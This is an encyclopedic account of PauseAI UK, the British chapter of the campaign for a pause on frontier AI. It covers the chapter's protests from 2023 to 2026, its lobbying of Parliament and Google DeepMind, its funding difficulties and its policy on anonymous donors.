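# PauseAI UK: how the British chapter of PauseAI began, who runs it and how it grew

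## The founding of PauseAI and the first London protests, 2023

PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI, an international campaign to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. That month two volunteers, Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller, held its first British protest outside the London office of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Stewart did most of the visible organising in 2023. Miller later became the chapter's director.

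### The open letter and Meindertsma's campaign

The idea of a pause reached the public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Published that March, it called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and the strongest then on the market. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter did not ask for an end to AI research in general. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open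 letter* (2023).

Meindertsma put his job on hold to start PauseAI because he could not ignore the existential risks from AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. An existential risk here means a chance of human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss. The campaign took its name from the open letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

By July 2023 more than 33,000 people had signed the letter but, as PauseAI complained in a press release, no company had done what it asked. For a protest in Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) had already argued that a company that stops voluntarily loses ground to its competitors, so governments have to impose the pause. It said a country that stops alone faces the same problem with other countries, and therefore asked governments to hold an international summit on the dangers of AI.

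### What PauseAI means by a pause

PauseAI's proposed pause would last until developers know how to build the systems safely and the public can keep them under democratic control, whereas the letter's pause had a minimum length. Training would never resume if PauseAI's conditions were never met.

The version of the proposal that PauseAI (2024) published in October of that year has a treaty at its centre, which every UN member state would sign. The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, and again before releasing one. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of three tests:

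- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network;
- its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its expected capabilities exceed those of GPT-4.

The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Four months later PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems". Several companies had by then released models stronger than GPT-4, so a threshold set at that level no longer singled out the most capable, or "frontier", systems.

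The best-known British objection came from Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, in a speech to a defence think tank on 28 April 2026. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, called a pause a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that Britain would be retreating from progress and that other nations would exploit the technology to their own advantage. The chapter replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it wanted an international agreement covering only the most powerful systems, not a unilateral halt while other countries raced ahead. Miller added that the country which hosted the first AI Safety Summit ought to lead the negotiations.

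Kendall and Miller were describing different policies. If a treaty bound the other nations too, none of them would be free to exploit frontier AI at Britain's expense, and Kendall's objection as stated would no longer apply. The harder questions are whether the United States and China would sign, and whether inspectors could catch a government that cheated. PauseAI has a fairly concrete plan to detect cheating by tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. Miller (2026) added in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised, which makes enforcement easier. Miller also argued that every major power has an interest in signing for as long as nobody can build such systems safely. That argument can persuade only governments that already share the campaign's view of the danger, and Kendall's speech was evidence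 that the British government did not.

PauseAI has also been less consistent about unilateral action than the reply to Kendall suggests. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, it first says that individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should" pause now, and only then argues for a global agreement. British volunteers had gone further in the summer of 2023.

### Outside Google DeepMind, 19 to 22 May 2023

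The plan for the first protest covered four days. Volunteers would stand outside DeepMind's office in Handyside Street, King's Cross, for two hours at midday on Friday 19 May and for three hours on the evening of Monday 22 May. Over the weekend, they would go to the Effective Altruism Global conference at Tobacco Dock in Wapping. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many people who worry about AI risk belong to it. Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student at University College London, meant the weekend mainly for recruiting.

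The planning page from PauseAI (2023) shows that the plans were tentative. The protest's aims were a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), public awareness, pressure on DeepMind and other companies, and momentum for a wider movement. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people and wanted to set a precedent for a regular protest, which they marked as "weekly?". The protest had to be lawful, carry no risk of arrest, and stay on the public pavement and off private land. Conversations were to be respectful and the tone "informative, inclusive and even humorous". Speeches were more likely than chanting, and costumes were possible.

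Most of the work fell to Stewart, who was to write the press release, post on three online forums and print a banner for two people to hold. The organisers would not order placards in bulk, because they lacked time and were not yet sure what the placards should say. The page lists candidate slogans, from "Solve alignment first" (alignment means making an AI system do what its makers intend) to a call for a global referendum on AI, which the organisers marked as more controversial. Stewart would hand out copies of the Future of Life Institute's letter instead of flyers.

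When Foot (2023) visited one session for the Camden New Journal article *Watch out! The robots are coming*, two people were there, Stewart and Miller, with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. Stewart told the paper that AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change" and that the economy was not ready for the disruption already under way. Miller, a 23-year-old research engineer in the AI field, described what researchers call take-off, in which an AI system improves itself, the improved system does so faster, and progress no longer happens at a human pace. Both said they were not targeting only DeepMind.

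Later reports in the Islington Tribune repeat the headcount. Foot wrote of a "two-man demo" in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* in June 2025, and a week later Loubser named the same two men in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the Tribune and the Camden New Journal are sister papers and Foot wrote for both. According to Foot, no other outlet covered the protest. The number of people who stood outside Tobacco Dock that weekend is unknown.

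PauseAI's dated list of its protests puts London first, on 19 to 22 May, followed by OpenAI's office in San Francisco on 20 May and Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May. *About Us*, the campaign's own history, instead gives the Brussels protest as the first, as does Fortune. Other evidence supports the list. The London planning page has the same dates, and Foot noted that cuts of 55,000 jobs at BT dominated the news on the day of the protest. BT announced those cuts on 18 May, which suggests that Foot meant the Friday session. Even if Stewart and Miller had appeared only on the Monday, they would have been a day ahead of Brussels.

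So London came first, and Brussels was third at best. The other version most likely arose because Politico and Euronews covered the Brussels protest, which was also much closer to the founder's home, while a local weekly covered the London one.

In its list of press coverage, PauseAI describes an Express article as being about the "First London protest (not officially PauseAI)" and lists the DeepMind protest separately. The article is probably about a demonstration on 24 May at UCL, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking, because PauseAI's list of protests also marks that one as unofficial. But the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group, credited the UCL demonstration to PauseAI and said BBC News had covered it.

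### From King's Cross to Westminster

After May, the London volunteers targeted the government instead of the companies for the rest of the year. The campaign had held from the start that only governments could impose a pause, and events in British politics then gave the volunteers occasions to act. On 30 May, Altman, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Around the same time, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to look into existential risk from AI, which the Campaign for AI Safety greeted as the big event of its week. On 7 June, the government announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety.

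PauseAI had called for such a summit in Brussels two weeks earlier, but nothing suggests that a handful of protesters brought it about. The Campaign for AI Safety credited Sunak's promise to the AI safety community as a whole, and singled out the academic David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety. After the announcement, the volunteers could accuse the government of doing too little about a problem it had publicly acknowledged.

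They were in Parliament Square the next day, 8 June. PauseAI's list records the date and the place, with no demand, organiser or turnout.

The protest of 29 June is much better documented. Protesters targeted the Office for AI, a unit of the technology department at 100 Parliament Street, and demanded that Sunak pause the development of more dangerous systems in Britain. Sunak had just set up an AI taskforce with an initial £100 million, led by the investor Ian Hogarth. In its press release, PauseAI pointed to a contradiction between Sunak's statement that the taskforce would also "dramatically speed up UK AI capability" and an article Hogarth had published earlier that year calling for the race to slow down. The protesters argued that Britain had an unrivalled concentration of AI safety experts, and that the autumn summit might come too late. One of them said that a global pause would become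 far more likely "if we implement a national one first!"

That is a call for Britain to pause first, a position the chapter denied holding when it replied to Kendall three years later. It is also hard to reconcile with PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, which holds that no single country can be expected to pause. The volunteers seem to have seen a national pause as a short first step. One of them suggested that Britain and the United States could stop only until the summit.

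In July PauseAI moved its protests to the Foreign Office and began calling for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month, and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, was to chair the council's first meeting on AI on 18 July. Volunteers gathered in King Charles Street for an hour on the afternoon of 13 July to put their demand to the council, which they chose because it was one of the few bodies where governments could form a treaty on such a pause. They returned on the day of the meeting. Stewart was the contact for the second protest, and the notice from PauseAI (2023) reused the first press release almost word for word, which suggests a very small operation.

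The next London protest took place in Parliament Square on Saturday 21 October, eleven days before the summit. Protesters demanded a global moratorium, and the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) described the event as part of an international day of protests. Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, previewed it in the Westminster Extra, another of the sister papers, as the group's "biggest protest yet" and called Stewart "one of the founders of Pause AI in this country". Stewart's part in the May and July protests supports this description. In February 2025 Jones, in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, credited Stewart and Miller jointly with launching the first British protest.

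Stewart's reasons went well beyond extinction. In the October interview, Stewart first cited lost jobs and disinformation, which Stewart thought would erode trust in democracy, then courts using AI in sentencing, cyberattacks, and governments with cheap and total surveillance. Stewart mentioned an AI takeover that wiped out humanity last, and was not sure that it was more worrying than the totalitarian outcome. On an effective altruism forum, Stewart argued that people can support a moratorium without believing that AI will lead to human extinction, because other global catastrophes are reason enough. Stewart told Foot that the motive was "a sense of fear and injustice". Stewart acknowledged that the government seemed to be taking the matter more seriously than others were, but said, "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough."

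On Wednesday 1 November the campaign went to Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, where the summit was opening. PauseAI (2023) called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI. It asked policymakers to regulate AI before training starts, arguing that a capability is hard to contain once it exists. It also asked companies caught in the race to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle. Meindertsma, named in the press release as PauseAI's director, praised Britain's leadership but complained of a lack of urgency. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already called a pause premature.

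The protesters did not get near the delegates. In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) described heavy rain, high metal fences and tens of police officers on foot, bicycles and horses. Placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, talked about having an eight-year-old sister and fearing that she would not live to be an adult.

Neither Foot nor Rowley gave a headcount for the autumn protests. Miller wrote in 2026 that the chapter's largest protest until about the middle of 2025 had drawn fewer than 50 people, so the "biggest protest yet" of October 2023 must have been under that number too.

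## Joseph Miller's leadership and the chapter's main campaigns, 2024 to February 2026

Joseph Miller, one of the two volunteers at the first protest, took over most of the chapter's organising during the next two years. He is an AI safety researcher who runs PauseAI UK while doing a doctorate in the subject at Oxford University.

In February 2025 Jones described Miller only as the co-host of a protest. By 27 June Foot was calling Miller the director of PauseAI UK. The chapter began to take up most of Miller's time around then, and Miller reported still running it largely alone. Miller started drawing a salary only after about two and a half years as a volunteer, which would be around the end of 2025 if counted from the first protest.

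At some point PauseAI advertised for a UK director, on a 12-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000 a year. It wanted someone who lived in London or was willing to move there, had led community organising or activism, spoke well on camera and understood how British policy is made. Applicants also had to support an international pause treaty. The director would plan national campaigns, deal with MPs and civil servants, talk to the press, set up local groups outside London and report to PauseAI Global's organising director. PauseAI intended to judge the director largely by the number of active members the chapter recruited.

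The advert is undated, but the duties included helping with future PauseCon events in Britain, so PauseAI probably wrote it in 2025, shortly before or after its first PauseCon. Miller was already doing much of the job by then. PauseAI may have considered other candidates, but it was most likely adding a salary to an existing role.

### Twenty people at a time

The chapter was tiny when Miller took it on. On 13 May 2024, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) put the London crowd at about 20. They chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, gave a speech accusing AI companies of mistreating workers and stealing other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had noticed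 less demand for freelance work since ChatGPT appeared, but was protesting mainly because she feared what later systems might do. The chapter's protests therefore included complaints about AI's present harms well before it allied itself with groups that specialise in them.

The next protest with a published headcount was no larger. Around 20 people met in Parliament Square on Sunday 9 February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris, to ask the governments attending for a pause treaty. Miller complained to Jones that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". Miller later blamed the low turnout on being busy and doing much less organising than usual, and said attendance always depends heavily on the work that goes in.

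### PauseCon and the mock trial, June 2025

On 28 and 29 June 2025, PauseAI UK ran the first PauseCon, a training conference for PauseAI's volunteers, in Shoreditch on behalf of PauseAI Global. Speakers included the academic David Krueger and Max Winga of ControlAI, another group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The organisers could lodge up to 50 people, who had to pay for their own travel to London. Miller put attendance at around 60. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), lists 96 people as having gone, but such pages often count everyone who registered, so Miller's figure is probably more accurate.

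Miller credits the weekend with two later projects. PauseAI Germany organised a petition that 150 German professors signed, and a volunteer named Didier Coeurnelle decided to start and fund a second PauseCon in Brussels.

On 30 June, the Monday after the conference, campaigners staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind, organised by Ella Hughes. They accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies pledged to test their models for serious risks and to be open about who took part in the testing. These pledges were not legally enforceable.

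According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), Google broke its commitments in March 2025 by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model, without the promised safety report. PauseAI conceded that models of that generation were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But it worried that if companies could ignore their commitments while the risks were low, nobody could hold them to account once the risks were grave. PauseAI ultimately wanted a moratorium, but for the moment it asked only that Google do what it had already promised.

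Hughes told Loubser that the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". Hughes also said that law graduates in Germany were struggling to find work because firms were giving entry-level tasks to AI. Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to developing AI safely and would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting", but did not address the accusation.

PauseAI had told Foot to expect more than 100 people, and afterwards called the event its biggest protest yet. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on the 2026 march, put the 2025 crowd at "just a few dozen". Both descriptions can be right, because no earlier London protest had reached 50 people. Conference attendees could have made up most of a crowd that size, and some attendees had come from abroad. One protester, Louis Bergman, had flown in from Philadelphia. The turnout is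 therefore weak evidence of support in Britain.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

The chapter then took the same complaint to politicians. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, repeats the three demands of the June protest word for word. The demands are that Google acknowledge a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and identify which governments and independent testers examine each model, and when.

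Volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures, and 63 politicians signed. Press reports rounded this down to 60. The signatories include former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and members of more than ten parties. Only 14 of the 63 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. Another 22 were peers and bishops, and 27 belonged to the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

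According to TIME, which received the letter before publication, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card, its usual summary of a model's safety tests, 22 days later. The card had only a brief section on safety, but on 28 April Google added a 17-page document that described specific evaluations and mentioned external testers without naming them. In early April, a Google executive had said that the model was an "experimental" release and had already been tested for safety. By then Google had opened it to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared this to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

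Google said it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, and outside firms including Apollo Research had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release.

The accusation is strongest on disclosure, because Google had promised to explain whether and how governments were involved, and for months it would not. It is weaker on testing, because the commitments called for independent evaluators only "as appropriate", which left Google a lot of discretion. The politicians also complained that only a "minimal" model card had appeared after a month, which understates the 17 pages of evaluations.

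Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. Miller told TIME that the chapter had chosen Google because it was nearby, and that the remedy was "real regulation" rather than voluntary pledges.

Miller has since pointed out that, a couple of months after the letter, Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The letter may have influenced Google, but the timing does not show that it did, because Google was already sharing models with AISI and journalists and AI governance experts had criticised its reporting since the spring. There is better evidence for a smaller effect. Google had ignored an earlier press enquiry about whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with governments,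 but it answered when a journalist asked again while reporting on the letter. The campaign therefore partly achieved its third demand for that model.

### The film screening and the Westminster Hall debate

In October 2025 the chapter held a screening in Parliament of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB-1047, a failed Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Miller first described the screening as a way to inform MPs and peers about what a British AI bill might contain and how hard the industry would fight it. Asked about attendance, he agreed that it was "quite small", with about two MPs, one Lord and four or five parliamentary staff.

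The debate on 10 December reached more people. It was held in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can raise a subject and get a reply from a minister but cannot vote. Miller says the chapter proposed the debate, helped to organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. The official record, in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025), supports much of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for their help in preparing for it and urged all MPs to read PauseAI's briefing.

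Miller believes that three MPs used the chapter's notes: Mohamed, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Shockat Adam, an independent. Lake and Adam did not mention PauseAI, so their speeches are the only evidence. Lake came closest to the chapter's position, calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public has some control over it. Lake thought Britain should bring the United States and China together to negotiate the ban. But Lake could have taken the idea from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had already called for such a ban, as Lake acknowledged, or from ControlAI, which had people in the public gallery.

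Adam described how lobbying had killed the Californian bill, the subject of the October film, so some influence from the chapter is plausible. But Adam also told MPs that the question about AI was "not whether to halt its progression" but how to make it safe. Mohamed warned at length about extinction, then asked for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee. If the chapter did supply their notes, the two MPs used its account of the danger but did not ask for a pause, its main demand.

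Most of the other MPs spent their three minutes on more immediate problems, such as chatbots that give mental health advice, sexual deepfakes and novelists' copyright. One said he had built an AI replica of himself for constituents to talk to and had shut it down that month. For the Conservatives, Ben Spencer called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. He also complained that the technology secretary was no longer promising general AI legislation in that Parliament. The junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, then replied for the government (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

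Miller has also written that several of the MPs who signed the Hassabis letter went on to speak in the debate, but only two of those who gave speeches, Mohamed and Lake, had signed it. Mohamed later tabled an amendment that the chapter had proposed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and asked the chapter for advice when he had questions to put to ministers. The chapter had wanted, among other things, a way to report to AISI cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Lake did not table the amendment but stayed in touch. Tabling an amendment only puts it up for consideration, and the chapter had not yet changed a law.

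### Brussels, February 2026

The chapter also ran the second PauseCon for PauseAI Global, in Brussels in February 2026. Organisers from around the world had two days of training, followed by a public conference in the European Parliament. Speakers at the conference included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament.

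Benifei argued that the Act's code of practice could be extended to models that companies use internally but have not released. This would close a gap in the chapter's demands to Google, which covered a model only once the public could use it. Miller hoped to work with Benifei on the change. Several volunteers later met their own MEPs.

### The march of 28 February 2026

Later the same month the chapter held its largest protest so far, this time with allies. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, a British group started at the end of 2025 by Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. According to Transformer, Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate on a question, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies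 more generally, also took part.

The marchers gathered on Pentonville Road by OpenAI's London office, walked to King's Cross, and stopped for speeches outside Meta, DeepMind and Google. Afterwards they ate a hot meal in a church hall and split into small groups to discuss their fears about AI.

PauseAI UK's own demand for the day was that the chief executive of every AI company declare support for a "pause in principle", meaning that the company would stop if all the others did too and independent auditors checked compliance. Hassabis had already said he would support one, according to the press release from PauseAI (2026), and the marchers wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. The demand was modest, because the conditions for a pause do not exist and a chief executive could agree without changing anything. PauseAI saw such statements as a first step towards binding international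 rules.

Estimates of the turnout differ widely:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | more than 300 | people marching |
| Transformer | about 300 | the march at its peak |
| Pull the Plug | 500 | the whole day, including the assembly |

The figures of 300 and 500 could both be right, because people came and went and some may have joined only for the assembly. Miller thought 300 was a cautious figure but highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd at once. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a scornful column for the Spectator, Evans (2026) reported 100 people at the opening rally, which is possible if others arrived later. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put the number in the thousands, which can be disregarded because it is far above every other estimate.

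The number of these people who came for PauseAI is less certain. Miller reported that PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and that the two groups were about equally represented on the day. One marcher who looked at the sign-ups guessed the ratio was three to one in Pull the Plug's favour.

Some of them had come over concerns other than extinction. Transformer reported that data centres and their water use came up often. An illustrator had spent six hours on a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", and a musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, gave a speech about corporate power that said little about AI. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, spoke about autonomous weapons.

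Miller had expected objections from people who worry mainly about extinction, writing before the march that most of them like the idea of a broad coalition but have misgivings once they have to work with groups that do not put extinction first. Miller had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere. Miller gave PauseAI UK separate branding, a separate sign-up page and its own demands to keep its message distinct. Lurken told Transformer that nobody had to choose between present harms and future dangers, and that the two sides needed each other to make an impact.

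The main argument for the alliance is that it reaches more people. The crowd was several times larger than any the chapter had drawn alone, and many in it were new to the subject. The marchers Transformer interviewed had not been following that week's main AI news, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Miller hopes to recruit people who come because of lost work or data centres and who may then also start to worry about losing control of AI.

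Some marchers who had come because of the risk of extinction complained afterwards that the speeches amounted to general hostility towards big technology companies, which they did not want their attendance to support. The blogger sayyesdono called the alliance "the worst possible popular front" in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, arguing that talk of doom is often nonsensical and has little to do with how people encounter AI. The blogger was also unimpressed that the march went past offices that were closed for the weekend.

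Press and campaign accounts of the march give some support to the worry about dilution. The fear of extinction came across, and even Evans noted how enthusiastically the crowd took up a chant that "every one of us will die" if companies build "Big AI". But the accounts by Evans, Transformer and Extinction Rebellion UK did not mention a pause in principle or what the marchers wanted from the chief executives. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote of "asking for a pause", but meant time for people to decide together what to build.

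## Becoming a separate organisation: money, board, volunteers and local groups, 2026

When the marchers set out in February 2026, PauseAI Global was still paying for everything PauseAI UK did. The chapter was a division of the Dutch foundation and did not seek its own donations. Global's support was due to end in June, after which the chapter would have to raise about £100,000 a year itself.

### How the federation works

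Global had reorganised first. In 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, and advertised four paid posts. That December a small paid executive team began to replace a leadership group of around twenty people. The new chief executive, Maxime Fournes, is a former AI engineer who had worked full-time without pay for two years, mostly building the French chapter. Meindertsma stayed on as chairman of the board.

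Global then adopted a federated model, in which national chapters are separate legal entities that raise their own money. It still gives new chapters some starting money and coordinates campaigns across countries. According to PauseAI's guide for national groups, it also coaches them, supplies flyers and posters, and offers small grants for particular activities.

Chapters gained more control over their money than over their message. Each must adopt Global's core values, mission statement, public positions and code of conduct. It can add to these but not contradict them. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that Global can revoke, and they pass important press enquiries to Global's communications director. PauseAI UK can plan its own campaigns, but if it dropped its demand for a pause, it could lose the right to use the name. Global keeps these powers because it fears that a fast-growing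 movement will drift from its purpose or that people with other aims will take it over.

PauseAI US is not part of this arrangement. It registered in California in January 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*, and works with the other chapters only informally. Fournes and Matilda da Rui, PauseAI UK's deputy director, noted the separation in one line of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), an appeal for donations to Global. Several readers thought one line was not enough. One argued that anything Global or PauseAI US does will reflect on the other while they share a name. Another would not donate to Global until it explained how closely the two had been linked at the start. Da Rui promised a fuller account later. PauseAI UK has the same problem, because British donors and journalists are no more likely to be able to tell the organisations apart.

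In the discussion under the appeal, a director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances, but said the chapter always brings its conversations with politicians back to extinction. A technical AI safety researcher replied that this was "quite different" from PauseAI in the UK.

### An older company with the same name

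It is unclear when or in what form the present chapter became a legal entity. A company named PauseAI UK Ltd has existed since 28 December 2023, about seven weeks longer than Global's foundation. CorpSignals' *Pauseai Uk Ltd*, a commercial copy of the company register, lists it as a private company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that many British non-profits use.

The company has one director, William Baird, who lives in New Zealand, and it shares its London address with about 3,200 other companies. Its last reported current assets were £557, far too little to have paid anyone's salary. This fits with Global having met all the chapter's costs.

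PauseAI's *Legal Information* page used to list this company as its British entity, but by May 2026 it gave details only of the Dutch foundation. Baird was not on the board that Miller described in July. Miller and the other board members may have taken over the old company or registered a new one, and the chapter's date of incorporation depends on which they did.

The chapter is not a registered charity, which Miller attributes to its political activity. Charities in England may campaign, but an organisation whose main purpose is to change government policy cannot be a charity. Global has charitable tax status in the Netherlands, so its donors there can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

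### Running short of money

In early June 2026 Miller reported that Global could pay until the end of the month and that the chapter had no money secured after that. One reader thought Miller had put the most important news too near the end of a long post, and asked whether the chapter now had a month to raise £25,000, a quarter of its annual costs. Miller replied that about £5,000 had come in since the post went up.

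By early July PauseAI UK had raised about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members of its community. It gave the figure on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to a project and get it back if the project misses its minimum target. It also said that it had enough money left for about three months of minimal spending, and that new donations would go on salaries and other core costs. At the chapter's usual rate of spending, £13,000 would have lasted less than seven weeks, so the minimal budget must have been about half the normal one unless the chapter had other reserves.

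Global was short of money too. The appeal by da Rui and Fournes warned that Global's funds would run out in October 2026, a deadline that did not apply to its chapters. They asked for at least $300,000 a year to keep Global's executive team and pay for two PauseCons. With about $1 million a year, Global could also give existing chapters meaningful support. Until it found that money, it could not rescue PauseAI UK. The two organisations were probably also asking some of the same people for donations, and da Rui was working for both.

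Fournes later told a worried reader that a large donation should keep Global going for another two months, which would take it to about December. If the money ran out, Global planned to go back to relying on volunteers.

PauseAI France had already become the first chapter to support itself, which PauseAI UK was also trying to do. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, while PauseAI UK was relying on donations.

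The British chapter outlasted its three months and organised marches that autumn, but it is unclear how much it had raised by then or from whom. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such a group, so this opinion is informed but not impartial.

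### The board and the anonymous donors

By June 2026 the chapter had two leaders on its staff, Miller and Da Rui, who had joined as deputy director. Da Rui had worked in AI alignment for three years and been an entrepreneur for more than ten, and had also worked on social movement strategy and run operations for non-profits.

In July the board had four members:

- Joseph Miller, the chapter's director;
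- David Wood, an author who chairs the London Futurists, a group that discusses future technology;
- Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI Global;
- Jonathan Bostock, an AI alignment researcher at Arcadia Impact, who had helped prepare the Westminster Hall debate.

Miller was the only one whom PauseAI had ever paid.

The board's jobs include approving donations from people who want to stay anonymous. Miller published a policy on these donations in July 2026, explaining that much of the money then available came on condition that the donors not be named publicly. Miller would have preferred to publish every donation but wrote that "beggars can't be choosers".

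The chapter risks serving a hidden interest, and Miller listed several possibilities. An AI company might want regulation that keeps out its competitors. An investor might pay for protests against a rival firm or want AI shares to fall. Another investor might want them to rise, because warnings about what a system can do also advertise its power. A foreign government might hope that strict rules in Britain would give its own industry an advantage.

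Donors can also have innocent reasons for secrecy. Some work for AI companies and fear retaliation. Others support political candidates and do not want the industry's campaign funds to target those candidates in revenge. Some also fund think tanks that would rather not be associated with protesters.

Miller considered letting donors hide their identity even from the chapter, so that it could not do them favours. But outsiders would be unable to check that the chapter did not know who the donors were, and it might accept money from someone under sanctions.

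Under the policy, anyone who gives more than £1,000 has to provide a name, an email address and a country of residence. The chapter then checks whether the donor is under sanctions, holds a prominent public position or is otherwise notorious. It is mainly worried about gifts above £10,000, but it sets the threshold at £1,000 because a donor could split a large gift into smaller ones.

Donors of more than £10,000 also give their nationality, the name on the bank account and where the money came from. They have to say whether they are acting for anyone else, including a foreign power, and whether they will still be solvent after the gift. They also have to say whether they have major financial interests in AI, not counting index funds and other broad holdings.

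A large stake in an AI company does not usually rule a donor out. Miller worried more about a stake that could pull the chapter's strategy in one direction, such as towards protesting against Anthropic but not OpenAI. The board must then make sure the gift has no conditions, and the chapter must return it if the donor tries to influence strategy. The same checks apply to advisers who steer other people's donations, because some of them can effectively decide whether a group gets funded.

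Miller told those still suspicious that the chapter plainly had no ulterior motive, because Miller had started out unpaid, most of the volunteers would never earn anything from the campaign, and funding protests was an unlikely way to make money. Miller invited them to an event to talk to the people there.

That is a good reply to the charge that the protesters are fake, but it is less convincing on the influence of donors. A donor can still influence which company's office sincere volunteers march on, and the volunteers would not necessarily know. Donors can also have influence without giving orders. If the chapter depends on one large gift, its leaders may avoid whatever might lose them the next one.

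The board offers some protection against compromising gifts. Wood and Bostock can see who the large donors are and have no salary at stake, so Miller would find it hard to accept such a gift without their knowledge. But Miller's pay comes out of the donations that the board approves, and Meindertsma also chairs the foundation that licenses the chapter's name. All four are long-standing members of PauseAI. Miller presented this as a strength because they represent the people the chapter speaks for, but it also means that nobody from outside the campaign checks their decisions.

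The policy does not require the chapter to publish how much of its income is anonymous, or to keep Miller out of the vote. Either rule would make the board's approval more reassuring without exposing any donor. Global has been more open, at least in the past. PauseAI referred readers of its donation page to a list of donors and the amounts they had given.

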